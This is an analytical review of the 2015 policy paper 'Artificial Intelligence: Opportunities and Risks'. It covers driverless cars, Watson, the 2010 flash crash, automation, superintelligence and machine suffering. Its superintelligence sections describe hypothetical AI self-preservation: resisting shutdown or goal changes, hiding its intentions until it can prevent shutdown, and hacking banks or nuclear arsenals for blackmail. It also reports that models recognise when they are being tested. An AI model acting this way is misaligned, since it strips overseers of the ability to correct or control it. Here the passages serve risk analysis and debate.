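# "Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks" (2015), the policy paper of Sentience Politics and the Effective Altruism Foundation

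## What the paper is, and its case about existing AI and jobs

*Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks* is a 2015 policy paper on the social and ethical consequences of artificial intelligence (AI). The Effective Altruism Foundation published it. The foundation is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good. The German original, *Künstliche Intelligenz* by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), appeared on 12 November, and an English version followed on 12 December.

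Four of the six authors belonged to the foundation. Adriano Mannino, a philosopher, was its co-president, and David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Lukas Gloor were research associates. The other two were Adrian Hutter, from the physics department of the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, professor of philosophy at the University of Mainz.

The paper starts with domain-specific AI, systems that perform well in only one field, such as chess or diagnosis. It then covers automation and unemployment, superintelligence (intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in every respect), and finally artificial consciousness. It proposes six "measures" in the executive summary and nine "recommendations" in the body, and the two lists overlap. The foundation still hosts the English summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with a notice that the paper is out of date and may not represent the foundation's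 current views.

Some attributions also credit Sentience Politics, a Swiss group that campaigns for animals, but both title pages name only the Effective Altruism Foundation. According to its *Transparency* page, Sentience Politics was founded in 2014 as a project of the foundation and became independent in 2017, so it was part of the publisher in 2015. However, the foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* describes the project's work as political initiatives for animals and research on animal advocacy, with no mention of AI. No known document shows that Sentience Politics wrote, commissioned or published this paper.

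### Driverless cars and "Doctor Watson"

Mannino and colleagues argue for existing AI before they warn about it. In narrow, well-tested fields, they hold, machines have already proved superior to people, and wider use would save lives. Driverless cars are their first example. In 2010, 1.24 million people died in road accidents worldwide, almost all of them, on the authors' account, through human error. Driverless cars are "demonstrably" safer already. Many people nevertheless distrust them, probably because drivers overrate themselves: the authors cite a study in which 93% of American drivers placed their own skill above the median. (The study, by Ola Svenson in 1981, questioned a small group of students, which is some way from American drivers at large.)

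The paper cites two references for the word "demonstrably", and neither is strong enough to support it. The bibliography lists the first under the title of an unrelated paper on handwriting recognition, but the author and magazine it gives match an article by Tom Simonite in *MIT Technology Review*, quoted on the blog Afflictor, about data from Google's test cars. Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, had presented the data at a robotics conference. According to PBS NewsHour's *Data shows self-driving Google cars safer than its human-operated counterpart* (2013), the cars braked and accelerated less sharply when they drove themselves, kept a safer distance and spent less time close to a collision. The comparison was with Google's own trained drivers. Google was therefore reporting on its own product, and its data measured smooth driving rather than crashes. The second reference is a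 CNBC item that reports the opinion of Bob Lutz rather than a safety study. Lutz knew the industry well, and Michigan Public's *Ex-GM vice chairman* (2017) introduces him as a veteran of BMW, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors.

Better data arrived within weeks of the English edition, but they settled little. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, 424,331 of them on public roads, with 17 accidents, none of them Google's fault. But the cars had test drivers aboard, and an article listed by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, reported that these drivers had stepped in to prevent 11 crashes, or roughly one for every 39,000 miles on public roads. In the same article, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that even the best data on human drivers miss minor collisions, which makes crash rates for human drivers and autonomous cars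 hard to compare. The test fleet had also driven too few miles to show anything about deaths, the statistic that opens the paper's case. Americans then died on the roads at a rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so 1.3 million miles of human driving would produce, on average, about 0.014 deaths.

Mannino and colleagues presented a prediction as an established fact, but a decade later the claim looks much better. In a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared human drivers with the cars of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, so their results call for some care, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a favourable choice of baseline. Deaths are harder to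 judge, because the average American rate would produce fewer than one over that distance. Waymo also drives in only a handful of American cities, whereas about nine in ten road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries.

"Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks" also takes an example from medicine. It cites an estimate that treatment errors kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals, and says that doctors, too, overrate their own abilities. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and from 2013 hospitals could rent it to help with tasks such as cancer diagnosis. The paper judges "Doctor Watson" partly superior to human doctors because it can take in and combine enormous amounts of information.

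The death toll is the wrong number for this argument because it covers wrong doses and surgical mishaps as well as wrong diagnoses, and a diagnostic program would prevent only some of these. The paper again relies on the press, an article in *Wired* and one in *Forbes*, for its claim that Watson is superior. It has stronger support in decades of psychological research comparing expert judgement with simple statistical formulas. In the meta-analysis it cites, by Grove and colleagues (2000), formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only a few studies. The paper then extends this finding to Watson on the grounds that such systems are practically made for statistical reasoning. This step fails because Watson had only recently moved from quiz shows to oncology and had no track record there, unlike a formula fitted to thousands of patients with known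 outcomes.

Watson's later record in medicine was poor. Auditors at the University of Texas found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had spent about $62 million on a Watson project that it never put to clinical use. In 2018 the health news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice from Watson's cancer product. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

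Yet the general claim about machine diagnosis has since gained much better support from quite different technology. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2025) reported a test in which an AI system and practising physicians worked through difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnosed up to 85.5% of its cases correctly, and the physicians about 20% of theirs. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not use reference materials, and the test included no everyday cases. Watson was the wrong system to rent in 2015, but its shortcomings were not a good reason to dismiss machine diagnosis permanently.

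### The 2010 crash and the four design criteria

The paper's first warning is about the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Mannino and colleagues blame algorithms that interacted with the market in unforeseen ways. They write that important shares lost more than 90% of their value before returning to their earlier prices.

The official report that the paper cites, by the staff of two US market regulators, explains how this happened. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and used a program that sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other buyers withdrew. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange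 broke the loop, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme share trades.

The crash is a good example of interacting algorithms, because each program did roughly what its designers intended and the damage came from the combination. It is a weaker example of AI, because the selling program followed a simple fixed rule, and a more intelligent one might have taken the falling price into account. The crash also strengthens the paper's point that a military system would be less likely to return to its starting position. The market recovered because people had installed a pause and could cancel trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

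The second danger is in credit scoring. An algorithm that rates bank customers may discriminate against certain groups even though nobody programmed it to. If a bank removes ethnicity from its data but keeps addresses, and addresses correlate with ethnicity, the program can still reproduce the old pattern of discrimination. A page later, the authors write that designers can build AIs free of cognitive biases, which could make political decisions more rational. They mean the errors psychologists have documented in people, such as overconfidence. The credit example shows a machine picking up a different kind of bias from its data, but the authors don't connect the two passages.

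Driverless cars also raise a question of values. If an accident is unavoidable, should the car protect its passengers first or minimize the total number of victims? "Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks" leaves this open and instead adopts four criteria for the design of AI from a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. First, experts should be able to understand how a system works. Second, they should be able to predict its actions. They should be able to do both early enough to veto a malfunction. Third, the system should be hard to manipulate. Fourth, if an accident still happens, it should be clear who is responsible.

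The crash shows what meeting the criteria would require, since trading in fractions of a second leaves no time for a veto. Manipulation also mattered. In April 2015, months before the paper came out, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader whom US prosecutors accused of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fill. He pleaded guilty the following year to wire fraud and "spoofing", as this practice is called. How much he contributed remains in dispute.

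Under Recommendation 1, "responsible use", the benefits of AI research should clearly outweigh its drawbacks, rational debate should replace prejudice and fear, legislators should reform outdated laws, and every large-scale application should meet all four criteria. The first two measures in the summary overlap with this recommendation. Measure 1 calls for a factual debate. Measure 2 goes further than the recommendation because it would oblige manufacturers to invest more in safety and reliability, on the grounds that commercial incentives favour performance over safety.

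Taken literally, Recommendation 1 is far stricter than its friendly wording suggests. The paper's introduction praises neural networks that rival experts at spotting cancer cells and teach themselves computer games. In 2015 nobody could explain in detail how such a network reached a given answer, so the first criterion, comprehensibility, would have kept these networks off the market. The paper also says that most domain-specific AIs of the near future will be relatively easy to make safe. It is hard to see how, if safety includes comprehensibility. A regulator would need to know how much explanation is enough and who must understand it, but the paper specifies neither.

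### Automation and the 47% estimate

Mannino and colleagues argue that machines can outperform experts and will sooner or later take over complex work. They say the wage for a task falls once a machine does it faster, more cheaply and more reliably than people. They cite the economists Tyler Cowen and Erik Brynjolfsson, and Brynjolfsson's co-author Andrew McAfee, for the forecast that income inequality will grow and unemployment could rise massively.

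The paper's one hard number on jobs comes from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, which estimated that 47% of American jobs had a high probability of becoming automatable within 10 to 20 years. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They used those labels to train a statistical model of how automation relates to the need for social intelligence, creativity and dexterity, and then scored 702 occupations with it. The 47% is the share of employment in occupations that scored above 0.7. It estimates what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs. The body of the paper reports the figure correctly, but the summary refers to "many economists" who think a massive rise in unemployment is possible within the same 10 to 20 years, and readers can easily confuse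 the two claims.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) criticized Frey and Osborne for treating each occupation as a single unit. People with the same job title do different things, and many of them spend part of the day on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with customers. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Such a large gap from a single change of method suggests that neither figure deserves much weight.

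Employment has not followed the alarming reading so far. American unemployment averaged 7.4% in 2013 and 3.6% in 2023, and it stayed between 4% and 5% through 2025. Counted from the paper's date, the window runs to 2035, so the forecast is still open. The paper concedes that similar predictions failed in the past, but it argues that current developments are different in character and that it would be reckless to rule out that the forecasts will prove right "at some point". Because that phrase sets no deadline, no unemployment figure can count against this version of the forecast.

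Early signs appear in narrower data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady.

Mannino and colleagues, following Frey and Osborne, also named creativity as one of three kinds of skill that would resist automation longest, and gave fashion design as the example. That prediction has not held up well, since by 2023 millions of people were using programs that write prose and draw pictures on request.

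### Who gains, and what the authors propose

Automation raises productivity and with it the average standard of living. Mannino and colleagues worry that the average can rise while the median person, the one in the middle of the income ranking, gains nothing. For example, if five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, the average and the median are both 40 thousand. If machines owned by the fifth person then take over part of the work, incomes might become 15, 25, 40, 55 and 165 thousand. The average has risen by half, to 60 thousand, but the median is still 40 thousand and the two poorest people earn less. Mannino and colleagues add that without regulation many wages could fall below subsistence.

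They carry the argument to its extreme with a scenario from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that engineers can run a detailed simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, a "whole brain emulation". Such a worker can be copied, and on fast hardware it thinks many times faster than a person. If the hardware costs 10,000 euros a year and the emulation works at ten times human speed, a year of skilled human work costs 1,000 euros. Employers would go on making copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost, so wages would sink towards the price of the hardware. Hanson therefore expects a population explosion among emulations and, for people who live on wages, ruin. (Whether the emulations would suffer at their work is a separate question, which the authors raise here and take up later.)

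Mannino and colleagues call this controversial and warn against treating it as the most likely future. They note that research such as the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne was far from simulating a brain. But the pressure on wages comes from cheap copying, so any software that can do a job would create it, even if no one ever scans a brain.

Recommendation 2, "acting with foresight", is to give researchers and decision-makers incentives to study such scenarios, with conferences, expert commissions and funded projects on the effects and safety of AI. The English translation has an error in Recommendation 3, where the text under the heading "Education" repeats the substance of Recommendation 4. In the German original, Recommendation 3 is that schools should give more room to computing and programming and less to memorised facts, use games for learning, and help prevent the compulsive use of video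 games and online media. This recommendation comes from a digression on the entertainment industry and has no counterpart among the six measures. The advice on programming has aged badly, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

Recommendation 4 and Measure 3 deal with income. The paper names three options: subsidies for human work, an unconditional basic income (the same payment to everyone), and a negative income tax, under which people below a threshold receive money from the tax office. It endorses none of them and asks for a systematic comparison. The last two can produce the same incomes. In the example above, a flat tax of 20% raises 60 thousand euros, enough to pay each of the five people 12 thousand. Their incomes become 24, 32, 44, 56 and 144 thousand euros, so everyone is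 better off than before the machines came. A negative income tax gives the same result if people earning less than 60 thousand euros receive 20% of the shortfall and people earning more pay 20% of the excess.

This assumes that people go on earning as before, which is one of the empirical questions the authors wanted money spent on. Vivalt and colleagues have since tested it in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), a study of 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked a little over an hour less a week than a control group, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. These reductions are real but small compared with the gains in the example. The experiment could not show how people would behave if everyone received the money, or if the work had disappeared.

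## The argument about superintelligence

The forecasts about jobs concern machines that replace people at particular tasks. Mannino and colleagues turn next to machines that would surpass people at all of them. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of unfamiliar environments. Superintelligence, in their sense, extends to scientific creativity, common sense and social skill, but it need not be conscious. They take much of this from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The authors do not number their argument, but it has seven steps:

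1. Machines can become more intelligent than people. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly and slowly, so deliberate research should manage it faster. Computers also have advantages over brains: their elements switch and send signals millions of times faster, a machine can fill a factory hall, and programmers can edit and copy software. (Brains still use less energy and cope better with damage.)
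2. Experts expect human-level AI this century. This step rests on a survey.
3. An AI can have any goal. Intelligence does not bring ethics with it, so the builders must put ethical goals in. Doing this without unintended results is the "value-loading problem". The step rests on a view of intelligence as skill in reaching goals, whatever they are.
4. Almost any final goal produces the same instrumental goals: to survive, to keep the final goal unchanged, to become more intelligent and to gather resources. This rests on reasoning about what would help a rational agent.
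5. An AI that improves itself could gain intelligence very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good.
6. Switching the system off may fail. A superintelligence would foresee the danger and behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent a shutdown. It might also use unknown security flaws to break into banks or nuclear arsenals and blackmail the world.
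7. The first attempt to give a superintelligence ethical goals may therefore be the only one.

Evolution shows that general intelligence is possible, but it provides little evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. Any being that asks where intelligence came from must live on a planet where evolution produced it, even if evolution failed on a billion others. The argument therefore requires separate evidence about when superintelligence might arrive.

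### The expert survey

That evidence is thinner than Mannino and colleagues make it sound. They write that a majority of the hundred most-cited AI researchers think human-level AI is likely in the first half of this century. The claim comes from a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to a hundred top-cited researchers, and 29 answered. The median year these respondents gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, so the "majority" consists of about 15 people.

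The full survey covered four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied (31%). Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2040. But 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and enthusiasts for general AI are likely to expect it early. Sceptics may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

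Survey results can differ greatly depending on who is asked and how the question is worded. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 100 of 123 respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

The German summary of the policy paper goes further than the survey, calling it "wahrscheinlich" (probable) that by 2100 AIs will compare to people as people compare to chimpanzees. The Effective Altruism Foundation's English summary, from a month later, calls this only "plausible", which fits the survey data better. The top-cited researchers gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it, which implies a little under a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2100.

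Mannino and colleagues also make the more cautious claim that, even under conservative assumptions, the chance of human-level AI this century is too large to neglect. The rest of their argument depends only on this claim, which progress since 2015 has made much easier to defend.

### Bentley, Häggström and the intelligence explosion

Some computer scientists rejected even the cautious claim. In October 2017 the European Parliament held a workshop on whether optimism about AI was rational. According to Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, Peter Bentley of University College London argued there that AI will never have the general intelligence to threaten humanity. The statistician Olle Häggström replied that even small and poorly understood chances of grave harm deserve attention. Both men, along with Metzinger and the policy researcher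 Miles Brundage, then wrote essays for the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The essays by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018) also appeared in Spanish, as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*

Bentley bases his case on three "laws". The first is that intelligence grows only under the pressure of new problems. A police system that reads number plates would not become cleverer by modifying itself, because its task never requires it to be. The second is that each kind of problem needs its own structure. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no algorithm beats all others on all problems. The third is that every gain in intelligence needs exhaustive testing, and the amount of testing can grow exponentially. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values has ten kinds of object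 to tell apart. With two such features it has 100, and with a hundred it has 10^100.

Häggström answers that the human brain already contains an algorithm with open-ended abilities. He writes that it takes dogmatic faith to be certain nobody will ever find another. This is a good reply to the "no free lunch" theorem in particular, because if the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. The theorem averages over all possible problems, including those without any pattern, whereas real-world problems share a great deal of structure.

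The argument from testing is better, but it limits how far anyone can trust a system, not how capable the system can become. Bentley quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems widely without a lot of testing, but companies in a race have an obvious reason to cut testing short. Bentley also wrote that no AI could use a single method for speech, driving, video games and investment plans, but general-purpose models have since taken over many tasks that once needed separate programs. New problems drove this progress, as his first law requires, but developers can produce new problems in large numbers.

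A more serious objection to the intelligence explosion applies even if machines become good programmers. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy. Suppose that a new generation of AI takes ten months to develop, with five spent on thinking and programming and five on waiting while computers run experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, development still takes five and a half months. Even if that part took no time at all, development would take five months, so it can never go more than twice as fast unless the experiments also become quicker or fewer.

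The experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey also thought a sudden leap unlikely. The median estimate across all four groups was a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner. The danger does not depend on an explosion, since a superintelligence that took decades to build could also have the wrong goals. But speed would affect how much time people had to notice and correct a mistake.

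### Goals and the charge of enslavement

Häggström illustrates the claim about goals with Bostrom's story of a paperclip factory. The factory's AI has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and converts the planet, including its people, into paperclips, although nobody intended any harm. The goal seems stupid to people because it conflicts with their own goals, but an AI could pursue it with great intelligence.

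The computer scientist Yorick Wilks objects that the story assumes a particular kind of machine. In the lecture slides *Danger Ahead with AI*, Wilks (2019) calls it a fallacy that all automata must be consequentialists, agents who judge actions only by their results. He says people could instead build Kantians, machines that follow moral rules, because the ethics of machines "is up to us". Mannino and colleagues likewise write that whoever builds a superintelligence is responsible for its goals. But they assume that an AI pursues exactly what its goal function specifies, and a machine that would not break certain rules would be less dangerous than the paperclip maker. The value-loading problem would remain, however, because the builders would still have to get the rules into the machine and make sure that it applied them in situations they had not foreseen.

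*Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who adds to the technical problem the philosophical one of which goals an AI should have. The paper does not answer this question and spends more time on critics who say that imposing human values on an AI would enslave it. It replies that "imposing" presupposes a true goal that the AI had before people interfered, and that no such goal exists, because whatever process creates an intelligence also determines its goals. Parents likewise shape their children's values without enslaving them, the paper argues, and even have a duty to pass on basic ethical attitudes. It adds that nobody can harm an AI in an ethically relevant sense unless it is conscious.

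The reply succeeds against the charge as stated, because a being that does not yet exist has no will to override. But it doesn't show that every choice of goals is acceptable. If parents could raise a child to want nothing except to serve them, they would wrong the child, even if it had no earlier wishes and never complained. The comparison with children therefore supports giving a conscious AI ethical values, but not a love of servitude. The reply also covers only the moment of creation. Developers often retrain existing systems, and "Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks" itself argues that a change of goal can be as bad for the original goal as destruction. If such a system were conscious, its developers would need a different justification for changing it.

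### The off switch

Resistance to shutdown is supposed to follow from almost any goal. At the workshop, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that a machine with the goal of survival might destroy people to achieve it, and that engineers should not build such stupid systems. Häggström replies that a machine can pursue survival without being given it as a goal. A paperclip maker, for example, produces more paperclips if it keeps running. It would also resist a change of goal, because it would judge the new goal by the number of paperclips that would result and find it worse.

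The argument is convincing for a system that plans far ahead and treats its own shutdown as something it can influence, but less so for one that completes a single task and stops. However, developers are building agents that work on their own for longer and longer, which brings AI closer to the first kind of system.

According to the off-switch step, such a system would also hide its intentions. To do so, it would need, among other abilities, to know when people are watching. Several evaluators have found that recent models often recognise when they are in a test. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but the finding is not evidence that any model is waiting for a chance to prevent its own shutdown.

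Whether developers get more than one attempt depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems. They have corrected many faults in chatbots after release, so in an ordinary sense they get plenty of attempts. But a system might behave well only while people can still correct it. Developers could then succeed with weaker systems for a long time and still learn little about how the first system that no longer needed to cooperate would behave.

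### Two rules for high stakes

Mannino and colleagues rely on two rules for high-stakes decisions, without claiming that a catastrophe is likely. The first is that costly precautions can be worthwhile even when the risk is improbable. The second is that people should not trust their own opinion too much when experts disagree.

The first rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 billion euros is an expected loss of 10 billion. A precaution that costs 1 billion and cuts the chance to 0.8% lowers the expected loss to 8 billion. The expected saving of 2 billion makes the precaution worth its cost, even though in 998 cases out of 1,000 it would not affect whether the disaster happened.

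The calculation assumes that the precaution works. If there is only a 40% chance that it does, the expected saving falls to 0.8 billion and the purchase is a mistake. In 2015 nobody could say how likely research on AI safety was to succeed. Precautions can also backfire. The paper lists Elon Musk among those who had warned about AI. On 11 December 2015, the day before the English edition appeared, he and others announced the founding of OpenAI to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the kind of commercial race that the authors feared.

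The rule also doesn't help with made-up tiny probabilities. Mannino and colleagues want AI to be a global priority if the probability of their scenarios is "more than merely infinitesimal". A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 8 billion people and a one-in-a-billion chance both meet that condition, but they call for very different policies, because the first means 8 million expected deaths and the second means eight.

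Sometimes people can replace the invented number with a calculation. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski begins his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) with the question of whether the first atomic bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, instead of multiplying a guessed probability by the value of the Earth. Nobody has a theory of superintelligence that would allow a similar calculation.

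In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the top-cited researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe, given human-level AI, at 8% on average. This figure is a guess, but it means that defenders of precautions against superintelligence do not have to rely on one-in-a-billion chances. They have more to prove about whether the precautions work.

The second rule supports the first. Someone who is 90% sure that Bentley is right, but would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if he is wrong, should put it at 1% overall, the figure in the example. For the same reason, Boucher (2019) does not answer the paper's argument by calling self-replicating robots "a speculated and unlikely future" in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Disagreement has also persisted among people who take the danger seriously. Gao, Acharya and colleagues (2023), among them Russell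 and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, warn of an irreversible loss of control over AI and note that researchers lack a consensus on how such risks arise.

Predictions of danger call for as much modesty as reassuring ones, and the paper is not always modest about them. Recommendation 7 says that economic and military incentives will lead to a dangerous arms race with a probability "bordering on certainty", but the paper cites no survey or model for this.

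### Safety research, a CERN for AI and the question of a ban

Recommendation 5 is that experts, investors and decision-makers should learn about the risks. The paper names four organisations that support this aim: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute in Boston and, for German speakers, the Effective Altruism Foundation itself.

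Recommendation 6 would require applicants for AI research grants to identify the safety-relevant aspects of their projects and take suitable precautions. Measure 4 in the summary calls on politicians to fund research. In 2015, according to the paper, MIRI was the only organisation that gave top priority to the theoretical and technical problems of AI safety. The field has grown a great deal since then. The leading companies have safety teams, several governments run institutes that test models, and funders support technical research and policy work, as Coefficient Giving does through its Navigating Transformative AI programme.

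Recommendation 7 calls for international cooperation so that countries do not compete by lowering their safety standards. Measure 5 offers CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, as a model. CERN works because its members want to share the cost of machines that none wants to build alone, and because none could expect large profits or a military advantage from leaving, whereas companies and armies do expect such gains from AI. A joint laboratory could do useful safety research, but it would not by itself stop anyone from competing outside it.

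The authors reject a ban on all risky AI research, arguing that it would be impracticable and would quickly move the research to countries with lower safety standards. Metzinger repeated the point about relocation in his 2018 essay, comparing such moves to tax avoidance, but he also asked the EU to ban research that risks creating conscious machines.

This is a sound objection to one country banning everything risky, but it has much less force against an international ban on a narrow target. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell signed it. MIRI now wants an international halt too, so two of the four organisations recommended in the paper have come to favour a kind of ban,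 and both want it to apply across borders. Relocation is also harder than it was in 2015, because the most capable models need large data centres full of chips from a few suppliers. It will become easier if better algorithms allow developers to do the same work with fewer chips.

An agreement would have to include at least the United States and China. In November 2024, according to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the kind of cooperation proposed in Recommendation 7, but it covers only one use of AI and is far from a treaty that inspectors could enforce.

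## The argument about machines that can suffer

A superintelligence could do enormous harm without feeling anything, and a much less intelligent machine might be able to suffer. Mannino and colleagues therefore discuss artificial consciousness in a separate chapter. They mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. There is something it is like to be a person or a mouse, but presumably not a pocket calculator. A conscious being can be harmed in a way that matters to it. The authors ask whether a machine could be harmed in this way, and what people should do as long as the answer is unknown.

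### Metzinger's four conditions

The paper takes its account of suffering from Metzinger, one of its authors, who later explained it at greater length in *Suffering* (2016). On this account, a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a "phenomenal self-model", represents negative states within that self-model, and experiences those states as "transparent".

Mannino and colleagues worry that researchers might put a simulated brain, along with many copies of it, into depressive states to study depression. To test the argument, suppose that researchers do this with a complete simulation of a human brain.

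The simulation can suffer only if it is conscious. People in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia don't suffer, and neither would a simulated brain in an equivalent state, even if its circuits resembled those of a depressed person. Whether a simulation that was "awake" would experience anything is disputed.

A phenomenal self-model is a conscious representation of oneself as a whole, and it makes a pain feel like *my* pain. A complete simulation of a human brain would probably include one, because human brains produce one, but a fragment of a brain probably would not. In October 2015, a month before the German edition, the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, which is very far from having a self.

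The negative state must then become part of the simulated patient's self-model, not just a log file entry such as "mood: 2 out of 10". The patient has to experience its own preferences as frustrated and want the experience to end, although it need not understand or be able to describe those preferences. Metzinger mentions depressive rumination, in which people lose control over their own thoughts.

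Transparency here is a technical term, meaning that the system experiences what it represents as real and doesn't notice that it is representing anything. If the researchers told the simulated patient that its despair came from a setting they had changed, it might believe them and still feel the despair just as strongly. If the patient could experience the despair as a product of its own processing, it would not have to identify with the despair, and on Metzinger's account it would not suffer.

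The researchers therefore face a problem familiar from experiments on animals. The more closely the simulation resembles a depressed person, the more they can learn from it about depression, but the more likely it is to meet all four conditions.

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, presents the conditions as necessary but does not claim they are sufficient. On this view, a machine that meets all four deserves moral consideration because it might suffer, while a machine that fails any one cannot suffer. The second claim is riskier, because if a condition is mistaken, machines that do suffer would be judged unable to. The self-model is the condition most open to doubt. In an interview published by Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021), in *Von Kühlschranklichtern, KI-Pubertät und Turnschuhen*, Metzinger said he was sure that consciousness can exist without self-consciousness, for example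 in deep meditation. If so, there might also be unpleasant experience that belongs to no self. He would not call it suffering, but it would not obviously be harmless.

Engineers might be able to remove transparency. Metzinger cites a suggestion by Agarwal and Edelman that a machine could keep its self-model and still avoid harm while recognising its experiences as representations. They add that this would need more computation. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could have the benefits of suffering without the suffering. If those doubts are right, companies may have a motive to build machines that suffer, since a system that cannot ignore its failures might learn faster.

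### Which machines could be conscious

Mannino and colleagues separate the question of whether any machine could be conscious from the question of which types could be. On the first question, they report a "relatively solid consensus" among experts that machines can be conscious in principle, at least in the case of neuromorphic computers, which they define as computers whose hardware has the same functional organisation as a biological brain.

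The evidence for a consensus is seven works by five authors: Hans Moravec, David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Nick Bostrom and Metzinger himself. None of them is a survey. In his article on whether people live in a computer simulation, Bostrom assumes that consciousness does not depend on biological material, and notes that this assumption is not entirely uncontroversial.

Chalmers does provide a strong argument. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, then experience must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced or fade away while the person still sincerely reports vivid colours and pains. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious. Critics can reply that no chip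 could do everything a living cell does, so the operation would be impossible.

Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers found much less agreement than the paper reports. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, 27% rejected it or leaned against it, and 29% were neutral. (The question was about what will happen, so more of them might accept that machine consciousness is possible in principle.) Guests on the podcast series in which Metzinger gave his interview also disagreed. According to the episode list in Wendland and colleagues, one held that there is no consciousness without life and another that robots will soon be conscious.

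The claim about neuromorphic computers is easier to defend, but largely because of how the paper defines them. Anyone who thinks that functional organisation produces consciousness must accept that a machine with a brain's functional organisation would be conscious. Real neuromorphic chips share only some features with brains, such as communication by brief pulses. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and does not reproduce the organisation of any animal's brain.

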